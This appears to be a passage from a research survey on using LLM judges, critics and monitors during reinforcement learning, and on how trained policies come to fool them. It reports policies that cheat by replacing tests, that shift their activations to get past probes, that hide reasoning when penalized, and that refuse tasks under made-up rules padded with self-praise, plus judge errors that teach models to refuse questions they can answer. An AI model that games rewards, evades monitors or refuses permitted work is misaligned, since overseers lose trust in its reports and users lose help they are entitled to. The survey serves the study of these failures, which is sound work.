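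The success on the first task may have been partly luck. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.8 solved that task only once in three attempts, so another run could have started from a wrong program. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times. When Haiku served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the second task in three attempts. A judge's ability on the task predicted the results better than its size did.

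The study covers four tasks, two of which showed no effect because the programs were correct from the start. Gozel is founding a company in this field and so has a commercial interest in the result. The method has limited use for a critic that checks only whether an answer makes sense, because some answers, such as a condolence letter, have no single correct version to match. It is more relevant to critics that also check facts.

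### Is checking easier than writing?

Sharing a model's weights would matter less if checking an answer were easier than writing one. People often spot their own typos on rereading, and a language model might likewise catch some of its own errors. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking is easier, but they expect similarity between models to affect the results there too, for example through shared stylistic preferences.

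Some evidence supports using a critic from the same model family. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family and still found many bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, although OpenAI had trained it specifically to do so. In the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the editing history. Withholding the history was enough to avoid most of the error, and the scores stayed close to the human ones, even though GPT-3.5 had also written the edits and another copy of it was giving inflated grades.

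In the interval task, however, the judge examined the faulty line and still gave the program full marks. The program merged the intervals from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge described this merge accurately and cited it as a reason for its score. Gozel found that the judge's own programs often contained versions of the same error. The judge had the rule wrong, so more careful checking would not have helped.

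Checking helps with slips, where the model applies the right rule on a second reading, but not with misconceptions, where it applies the same wrong rule both times. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors on its mortgage questions to false beliefs rather than random variation.

A critic can detect most incoherence from the answer alone. It is also unlikely to share the policy's tendency to write unreadable strings, since a language model would hardly ever write "dhdhdhdh" before training rewarded it. The critic is more likely to share the reward model's errors in scoring such strings. Both may be language models that saw nothing similar in training, and their scores could be wrong in the same direction.

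The correlations in this section come from readable text, so they are a poor guide to how often a critic accepts nonsense that the reward model rewards. A developer can measure this by collecting nonsense that the reward model scores above ordinary answers, such as the strings that Zhang and colleagues found, and counting how many the critic accepts. If the critic accepts 30 of 100 such strings but only 5 of 100 pieces of nonsense that the reward model scores low, the two models tend to miss the same errors, which the critic's average miss rate would not show.

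## What happens when a model is trained against a critic

A test on a fixed collection of nonsense measures how well the critic works before the policy is trained against it. Once the critic's verdict counts towards the reward, the policy adapts to it. Any rule for combining the two scores produces one number per answer, which GRPO uses like any other reward. Training therefore pushes the policy towards answers that both models accept, such as the gibberish that the critic wrongly passed in the four-answer example.

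### One new reward

If training includes a KL penalty, an exact formula describes the policy it would eventually reach. Let R(y) be the combined reward for an answer y, with π₀ again the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus the penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) × a constant

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. Differentiating the objective with respect to the probability of a single answer y, with all probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant that is the same for every answer. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

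Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that one in a million of the starting model's answers is nonsense that both the reward model and the critic accept, and that this nonsense scores 3 points more than good answers do. After training, the odds of nonsense against good answers are 0.000001 × exp(3/β).

| β | Odds of nonsense against good answers | Share of outputs that are nonsense |
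|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.1 | about 10 million | nearly 100% |

A developer who lowers β from 0.3 to 0.2, perhaps to let the policy learn more, turns a rare fault into the usual output.

A better critic helps, but nonsense still takes over at a somewhat lower β. Suppose the critic now rejects 99 percent of this nonsense, and the failing score is low enough that the rejected answers practically disappear. The remaining nonsense starts at one in a hundred million, so at β = 0.2 its share falls from 77 to about 3 percent. At β = 0.15, however, the share is back at 83 percent. The critic's miss rate reduces the odds of nonsense by a fixed factor, while the effect of its lead in reward grows exponentially with 1/β. The better critic therefore lowers the β at which nonsense becomes the majority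 only from about 0.22 to about 0.16. Many training runs set β far below either value, or at zero. At zero, only the highest-scoring answers remain at the optimum, however rare they were at the start.

The formula doesn't predict how long the policy takes to get there. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step samples 102,400 answers, so a fixed policy would have about a 10 percent chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer at least once. Training can raise that chance. Answers that contain a little of what the two models overrate may be fairly common, and each update that reinforces them makes more extreme versions more likely. Only experiments can show how quickly this happens with real judges.

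### Larger judges fail later

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta in which one LLM judge supplied the whole reward, with no separate critic. A stronger model provided the judge's training data and later checked the results.

The design follows the one Gao and colleagues used in 2022. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

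Some of the small judges gave a score without first writing out any reasoning. Most policies trained against such a judge eventually earned its maximum score of 9. The gold-standard judge's scores for the same policies rose and then fell, for every pairing of judge and policy. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Two attempts to stop policies from exploiting that judge failed. The first added a KL penalty, tried at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1. Its failure is consistent with the formula, since even at β = 0.1 a 3-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about ten trillion. The second gave the judge a list of grading criteria that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt. The criteria made the judge more accurate on a fixed test, but the policies still exploited the judge.

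### Worthless answers that a stronger judge approved

The other small judges reasoned before they scored. They first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then trained with GRPO to match its scores. For a predicted score p and a gold-standard score s, their reward was

1 − (p − s)² / 81

or −1 if the judge failed to produce a valid score.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the scores declined. By the experiment's standard, only the two larger reasoning judges succeeded.

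Liu and colleagues then read about 100 of the answers and found one strategy throughout. When asked for a short essay on the habits of successful people, for example, the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added text praising its own response. The gold-standard judge gave this refusal a 9, even though it had already been instructed to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor. Several further rewrites of the instructions did not help.

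The same policy also did well in creative writing on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another model, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6 percent, and only OpenAI's o3 scored higher among the 28 established models. It scored 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, within two points of o3 on both. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models.

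Distillation may be part of the explanation. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, the policies' gold-standard scores fell again. A small judge trained to reason like the gold-standard judge may share its weaknesses, so a policy that fools one also fools the other. But GPT-4.1, which wasn't used to train any of the judges, also preferred the worthless answers.

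This result is discouraging for a developer who wants to add a critic. gpt-oss-120b was much larger than the judge the policy had trained against and had not scored the policy's answers for the reward, but it would still have passed these answers if it had served as the critic in a gate. The answers were also readable, so to catch them, a critic would have had to notice that they didn't do what the user had asked.

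### Errors that carry over to other judges

A policy can learn to fool judges it was not trained against, even without any distillation between them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, using the model as its own judge. The model wrote four answers to each question and graded them without seeing the correct solution. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones, in two rounds of up to 96 updates. Zhou compared every final answer with the known solution, which played no part in training.

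The judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. The wrong answers had become more convincing. They contained arithmetic mistakes but were well formed and, on average, shorter than before, so the judge was not simply rewarding length or layout. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy did not widen. This indicates that the judge's reward, rather than the training method, inflated the pass rate.

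Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the training run that affected the panel least.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three together, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

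The last row is the closest to using a critic as a gate on a reward model, since an answer passes only if every judge accepts it. After training, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. If the three judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the panel would have accepted about 497 on average. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge's high miss rate, which training had raised for all three. Correlation between the judges' errors accounted for only a small part.

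Using unanimous approval as the reward was even worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. Qwen3-14B, which was not used to compute that reward, accepted 56 percent of the wrong answers before training and 85 percent afterwards.

Zhou gives a proof of why extra judges help so little. Zhou assumes that each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and that the panel uses a voting rule where an extra vote to accept never turns a pass into a fail. The panel is then also more likely to accept more plausible answers, so a policy that learns to write plausible errors is more likely to get them past any such panel. The proof only applies if the judges' verdicts all depend on the same sense of plausibility. Real judges differ more than that, as the Llama judge's lower acceptance rate shows.

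Whether a judge can be fooled often enough to matter also depends on how often the policy is wrong. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of correct answers rejected

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, the same model got 84 percent of a related set of problems right, and the gap after training was only about 9 percentage points. Chance plays a part as well. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation and two did not.

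The room for such a gap with a coherence critic depends on the policy's current accuracy. It would seem small while the policy nearly always makes sense, but it grows if the policy becomes less coherent during training, as Karpathy's did when it drifted from arithmetic into nonsense. Zhou's policy, by contrast, kept its accuracy while its errors changed.

One kind of judge remained reliable. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This worked because the judge solved 93 percent of these problems correctly. The method fails when the judge's own solution is wrong, as Gozel's duration task showed.

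### Random errors are harder to exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested an arrangement closer to the proposal. The main reward had a known flaw, and a second model, which they call a monitor, flagged answers that seemed to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments:

- In a coding environment, a program earned 3 points for passing all its tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the policy could replace the tests with its own.
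- In a medical chat, an answer earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, or 0.5 for being wrong in the way the patient had suggested.
- In biography writing, the reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that were true and the quality of the text. The number of facts counted double, so the policy could gain by inventing them.

The researchers trained each configuration with ten different random seeds, for 400 steps in the first two environments and 200 in the third. They tested two types of monitor, a probe and an LLM judge. The probe was a small classifier that read the policy's activations and had been trained on data from other tasks. The judge, Qwen3 235B, was given a general description of cheating that did not mention the flaw.

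Most of the experiments used the coding environment, where every run on the standard problems learned to cheat if there was no monitor. Most runs still learned to cheat when each flagged answer carried a 3-point penalty, whichever monitor did the flagging. Yet the LLM judge had been 86 percent accurate on a held-out test beforehand, catching 67 percent of the cheating answers and wrongly flagging fewer than 4 percent of the others.

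To test whether accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct verdicts at random until they were 90, 70 or 50 percent accurate. At 90 and 70 percent, the simulated monitors prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the policies trained against them could program at least as well afterwards.

Their calculation for the 90 percent monitor shows why the pattern of errors matters. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points and loses 3 points nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35 percent of the time and loses 3 points one time in ten, for an average of about 1.25. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average, and because the monitor's errors are random, no style of cheating averages more than 0.8. If a monitor is also 90 percent accurate but always misses the same tenth of cheating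 answers, those answers earn the full 3.5 points every time, and the model can learn to produce them during training.

By the same arithmetic, a random monitor has to be at least 82.5 percent accurate for honest work to score higher than cheating. At 70 percent, cheating averages 1.4 points and honest work 0.65. A monitor this weak still did about as well as the real ones, which suggests that they lost much of their accuracy during training.

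The real monitors failed in different ways. Cheating answers that got past the LLM judge were more likely to include text that made them look legitimate. One kind of reassuring explanation appeared in 5 percent of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29 percent when the policy trained against the judge. Each such feature on its own, however, correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes. Against the probe, the policy first learned to produce cheating answers that the probe had always tended to miss. Later, its internal activations also changed in ways that lowered the probe's score, even though the reward contained no information about how the probe worked.

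The policy in these experiments wrote no reasoning before its answers. Baker and colleagues, whom Wong and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that when a model does write reasoning, penalizing the content of that reasoning can teach the model to hide it without changing its behaviour.

The policy also evaded judges it had not trained against, as in Zhou's study. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent, the accuracy of three other LLM judges, from different companies, dropped by 30 to 34 percent. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

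### How hard to penalize

When the monitor rarely flagged an answer or took off only a few points, the penalty had no effect, and the policy learned to cheat without evading the monitor. Heavier penalties and lower thresholds made cheating less frequent. However, the larger the penalties were relative to the rest of the reward, the more the policy shifted its activations to get past the probe. This second relationship was fairly weak, with a correlation of magnitude 0.24, compared with 0.65 for the effect on cheating.

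Dropping flagged answers from the update instead of penalizing them removed the incentive to change the activations, and no such shift appeared with the probes. In some runs, the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping answers brought no benefit with LLM judges.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to drop every answer that cheated, four of ten runs still learned to cheat. They counted a program as cheating only if it replaced the tests and also failed the real ones. Correct programs that replaced the tests stayed in the update and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests. Something similar could happen with a critic that drops only incoherent answers. If the policy picks up an odd phrase that sometimes leads to nonsense, training on the coherent answers that contain the phrase would keep reinforcing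 it.

A successful run can damage the monitor too. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the policy never cheated, but the probe at first wrongly flagged about 60 percent of its answers. Training gradually shifted the policy's activations until the flags stopped. Afterwards, the probe caught 48 percent of cheating answers from other runs, down from 89 percent. The policy's answers showed no sign of this damage, and the probe would have been much less useful if cheating had started later.

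### When the penalty produces gibberish

In 12 of the study's 670 training runs, the policy stopped solving problems. Some of these policies returned a single irrelevant line of code or an empty answer. Others filled the page with blank space, and some started a program and then broke off into garbled words from several languages. A different reward scheme caused two of the 12 collapses, and the monitor's penalty caused the other ten.

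For example, suppose the policy in the coding environment writes sixteen programs for a hard problem and none of them works. Fifteen compile and earn 0.5 points, but the monitor flags them, rightly or wrongly, which lowers their scores to −2.5. The sixteenth is empty or garbled, so it earns nothing, but the monitor doesn't flag it. Its score of 0 is the best in the group, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9. If the penalty were twice as large, even a correct program that the monitor wrongly flagged would score lower than an empty one.

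Degeneration was most common with a double penalty that rose in proportion to the probe's score, where it affected 40 percent of runs. Nearly every answer lost some points under that scheme, so the easiest way to gain was to write text that didn't trigger the probe. A second model used to detect something other than incoherence can therefore cause the incoherence that a coherence critic should catch. Developers who already penalize flattery or false claims have an additional reason to check that the answers still make sense.

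The biography environment needed such a check, but a very simple one had a gap. After an early version of the policy started producing extremely simple statements, Wong and colleagues added a coherence penalty for text below grade 15 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade level from the length of sentences and words. Policies that learned to cheat commonly wrote at grade 25 to 30 or above, in long sentences full of invented dates and names, so the penalty didn't apply to them.

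### Designs that held up better

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from the coding environment to redesign the monitors for the other two environments. They lowered the thresholds so that the monitors flagged more answers, and they switched to a more capable LLM judge. When the monitor was a probe, they dropped the flagged answers instead of penalizing them. They also replaced some of the hardest training problems with easier ones.

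In the medical chat, both redesigned monitors reduced flattery of the patient's wrong suggestion to the level of a policy trained without the flaw. Medical accuracy fell by about one percentage point with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe's threshold was so low that, on a test set, it flagged 75 percent of the flattering answers and 48 percent of the others. A false alarm rate that high would make a gate unusable, but it does less harm when flagged answers are only dropped.

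In biography writing, the original LLM judge had no effect, while the redesigned one cut the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points. With the redesigned judge, 32 percent of the stated facts were true, compared with 11 percent without a monitor and 49 percent for a policy trained on the intended reward. The redesigned probe reduced cheating by only 9 points. It caught 68 percent of invented answers in its test data but only about 30 percent of those the policy produced as it began to cheat.

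Easier problems reduced and delayed cheating even without a monitor. In the coding environment, all runs on the standard problem set learned to cheat, compared with 60 percent of runs on an easy set, which began about 70 steps later. When honest solutions succeed more often, the policy has less to gain from cheating. For a coherence critic, the equivalent would be to avoid prompts so hard that the policy's sensible answers all score badly.

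Another effective monitor was a probe trained on cheating answers from three earlier runs of the same environment. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the probe, the policy did not learn to cheat in any of them, and its activations did not shift. On new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the policy's activations shifted as much as they had against the ordinary probe. Training twice to protect one run would also be too expensive for most large models.

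These experiments all used one small policy and flaws that the researchers knew in advance. Every design either left some cheating or reduced performance.

### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues measured each small judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 examples, using a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. They then trained policies against each small judge.

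| Judge | Agreement before training | Gold-standard scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation, then GRPO | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation, then GRPO | 89.3 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
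| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 86.0 | rose, then fell |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with nearly equal agreement (85.9 and 86.0) had opposite results. The scores that kept rising aren't a good reason to favor a judge either, given what the Llama policy had learned to write.

Wong and colleagues found the same thing with larger judges. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate on the test set, at 85.2 and 85.7 percent. But policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the coding problems, while those trained with Qwen solved 12.7 percent, barely more than before training. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Reasoning improved the Qwen judge's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM 5.1's.

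A critic's accuracy on a fixed test set is an average over answers that the policy may soon stop writing. If a critic is wrong about one kind of nonsense and right about everything else, and that kind makes up 1 percent of the test set, the critic scores 99 percent. Once training has led the policy to write almost only that kind of nonsense, the critic is wrong nearly every time, even though it has not changed.

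It is more useful to measure the critic's accuracy on what the policy is writing now. This requires fresh labels throughout training, from a source that the policy cannot fool. Zhou had known solutions, and Wong and colleagues could run the real tests. For open-ended text, another LLM judge may not be a reliable substitute, because both studies found that such judges had lost accuracy on the same answers. Some of the labels would probably have to come from people, who would have spotted the refused essay at once.

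### How long a judge lasts

Karpathy estimated in his conversation with Patel that a judge might last ten or twenty steps but not a hundred or a thousand. Ten or twenty looks too pessimistic for these experiments. Wong and colleagues used the first 20 steps as a baseline because cheating had not yet emerged, and Liu and colleagues' policies improved for some time before their gold-standard scores fell. Karpathy's doubt about longer runs fits better. Zhou's policy needed fewer than 200 updates to get its judge's approval, most of the monitored coding runs failed within 400 steps, and every judge without reasoning failed within Liu and colleagues' 1,200 steps.

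However, the amount of training in a step varies between studies, because the number of answers per step and the size of each update differ. A judge that stays reliable for 300 steps in one study may fail sooner in another, so DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps is no safer to copy than Karpathy's estimate.

A long period of slow progress also doesn't prove that a judge is safe. The policies trained against reasoning judges improved slowly for at least 700 steps before their scores shot up, so a developer who stopped watching at step 600 would have missed the change. But when Wong and colleagues extended the coding runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps, neither the rate of cheating nor the policies' performance changed significantly.

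## What the trained model learns from the critic's mistakes

A critic can also make the opposite mistake and reject good answers. The earlier calculation of when to act on a critic's flags counted each false alarm as one wasted answer. The harm is greater if the policy generalizes from the rejection and stops giving good answers to questions it never saw in training. Language-model graders more often err by accepting bad answers than by rejecting good ones, but there are exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, cites a reward model for mathematics that passed only 2 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39 percent of correct ones.

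### The capitals of former states

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined which of a grader's errors carry over to new questions. In 814 training runs, they taught two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above one half. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps on 750 questions, and the policy was then tested on about 750 others.

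Most of the judges were small open-weight models that took a question and an answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50 or 35 percent of the answers.

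Strictness has a price that no judge can avoid. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts only a share A of all answers, it has to reject at least

1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. On one dataset, 83 percent of Llama's answers were right, so even a perfect judge that accepted 35 percent would reject about 58 percent of the right answers. Judges differ in which right answers they reject.

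Seventeen of the 750 training questions in that dataset asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but Qwen3.5-9B rejected eleven of those twelve answers at the strictest setting. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96 percent chance of being correct, below the 98 percent threshold.

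Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day countries that were not in the training data. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 current ones. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of the questions about those 187 and 1 percent of those about the 65. When trained with three other strict judges, it lost 89 to 94 percent of the former capitals it had known. The Qwen policy lost 53 to 82 percent.

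GRPO helps explain why a few rejections have such a strong effect. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" seven times in a group of eight and "I don't know" once. The advantage of "I don't know" is −2.65 if the judge accepts "Rome" and +2.65 if the judge rejects it. A false alarm therefore trains the policy toward "I don't know" instead of away from it.

### Errors about one answer and errors about a kind

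Most of the wrong answers that a judge rewarded did not affect the policy's answers to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The policy had memorized each rewarded error for its specific question.

The same was true of a grader's correct knowledge. Yue and Vance trained policies with the answer key, with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, and with a judge that could see the correct answer. On new questions, these policies were about as good at choosing which to answer as the untrained policy was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed most. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one additional answer in a hundred. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*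 (2026) reports a similar result for another training method, whose advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones largely disappeared when it was compared with a good confidence estimate made after the untrained model had answered.

Yue and Vance built graders with deliberate errors to test which errors' effects spread to new questions. For each error, they divided the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

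| Error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarding an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers to a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that all the judges accept | 26% |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers to eight types of question | 77–87% |

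An error spreads if its pattern is detectable from the question or from the policy's own answer. A direct test found no reliable difference in this respect between false passes and false alarms. For example, the made-up refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment, which suited almost any prompt, were false passes that spread.

The form of an answer spreads especially easily because it doesn't depend on the question. In an extra experiment with smaller policies, the policy in one run without a KL penalty ended up answering 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge rewarded it.

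### Editing twelve verdicts

To test whether the judge's verdicts on the twelve capitals caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections and edited only those twelve verdicts. They used a more lenient threshold, at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5 percent of the new former-state capitals on average over three runs when the copy accepted all twelve answers, and 90 percent when it rejected them all. The policies abstained on 8 and 6 percent of the ordinary test questions, so the edit had not made them more cautious in general.

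With a copy of a stricter judge, four rejections had nearly as much effect on Llama as twelve. Llama refused 31 percent of the capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85 percent when four were, and 97 percent when all twelve were. The Qwen policy refused 15, 41 and 76 percent in the same three cases.

The verdicts on neighbouring questions also mattered. When Yue and Vance spread the same number of rejections randomly across the training questions, Llama stopped giving 95 percent of the former capitals but also 60 percent of the current ones. It learned to separate the two groups only when the grader rejected one group and mostly accepted the other.

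The policy also learned a cruder rule than the judge's. Llama refused to give between 62 and 95 percent of the former-state capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted. At the more lenient threshold, one judge rejected 44 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states, but the policy trained with it refused only 7 percent. So a critic's false alarm rate on one kind of answer doesn't directly predict how often the policy will refuse to give that kind of answer.

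Training had made Llama refuse to name capitals, but it could still produce most of them. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals, it gave the right answer for 94 percent of the capitals it had refused to name.

Training did not always preserve the model's knowledge, however. On another dataset, the answer key itself rejected more than a third of the right answers because they were worded differently. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, these models were right 4 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent before training.

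### Why the loss is easy to miss

A developer who watches only accuracy and the abstention rate won't notice that a policy has stopped answering a category of question. Policies trained with the strictest judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same abstention rate. The judges concentrated the refusals on certain kinds of question without increasing their number.

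At the more lenient threshold, Llama lost an average of 42 percent of the former-state capitals with one of the four judges and 38 percent with another. The loss in individual runs ranged from 10 to 68 percent, so a single trial run could have missed it. A developer might well choose this setting because it looks even safer on new questions. With these two judges, Llama earned 81 to 82 points out of 100, about the same as at the default threshold, and gave a third as many wrong answers.

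The problem extends beyond former states. Yue and Vance had noticed that the judges also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Policies trained with the strictest judges refused 83 percent of new questions of this type that Llama had reliably answered before training. The figure was 42 percent with random rejections and 3 percent with the answer key.

Using more judges did not solve the problem. Yue and Vance trained policies with a majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35 percent of answers. The panel was better than any of its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The policies refused to give 85 percent (Qwen) and 95 percent (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76 to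 88 percent of cases. A more lenient panel would have rejected two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

### Rewarding agreement with earlier answers

Because so little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance also tried a reward that doesn't use a grader. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

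Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this method scored on average 0.2 points below the answer key, well within the margin of error. The Qwen and Llama policies refused only 9 percent and 11 percent of the former-state capitals, respectively. The method used 24,000 short samples per run, while a judge might have to score up to 30,720 answers.

The method works less well when a policy is consistently wrong. On one dataset, the Qwen policy's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47 percent of the time. Training still rewarded them, and the result was 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but a developer needs labelled answers to find the right number, and 100 labels gave only a rough estimate. The method also scored 2.0 points lower than Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge and 3.1 points lower than the judge that could see the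 correct answer.

Like a judge that answers first, this method can't easily replace a coherence critic, because good answers to an open-ended request seldom match.

### Would a coherence critic have the same effect?

Yue and Vance studied short factual answers, where the policy could always fall back on "I don't know". If a coherence critic rejected valid but unusual writing, the policy would instead have to write differently, and it might abandon that whole style. This is an inference from the results on factual questions. Yue and Vance considered testing open-ended requests, but two judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so they did not train a policy on such requests.

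*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows what a policy may do when it cannot abstain. The researchers trained models on arithmetic problems with a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers of a certain form. When it rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models eventually became good at arithmetic, so the researchers classify the effect as a delay. But a user who had asked in English would probably object to the first model's Chinese answers, and the checker's false alarms made the second model's text worse.

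False passes reduced accuracy more in the same experiment. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote imitation code with invented results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", they mostly kept reasoning correctly and added the word at the start, though their accuracy stopped improving too early. The outcome depended largely on how common the rewarded habit was at first and whether it appeared with good answers.

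Evidence from ordinary prose shows that the effect of penalizing a style can carry over to new prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to look for habits that a reward model seemed to encourage and another to subtract points for each habit. In counselling conversations, training on the reward model alone raised the share of replies beginning with "Okay" from almost none to about 60 percent. With the penalties, the share grew in the same way until one of the penalties covered that opening. On new prompts, the penalized policy's replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. These penalties were deliberate and improved the replies, but the effect of a mistaken penalty on a valid style could spread in the same way.

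It is less clear whether models mark down valid writing because it is unusual. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared 17 reward models' scores for mainstream American English and African American Language. All 17 gave lower average scores to answers that a program had translated into African American Language. The translations may partly explain this, since reviewers had rated the program's output as only moderately natural. On pairs written by people, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version and nine favoured the African American Language version. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found that reward models scored isolated words from the dialect higher than mainstream ones, but penalized the dialect in longer reasoning texts by an amount that varied with the task and the model.

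Evidence on predictability is mixed too. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that judges rate text they find easy to predict higher than human raters do. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether training strengthens this preference. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models compare short stories at successive stages of training. When asked which story was better, the models showed no detectable shift towards the more predictable one, though the data could not rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differed most.

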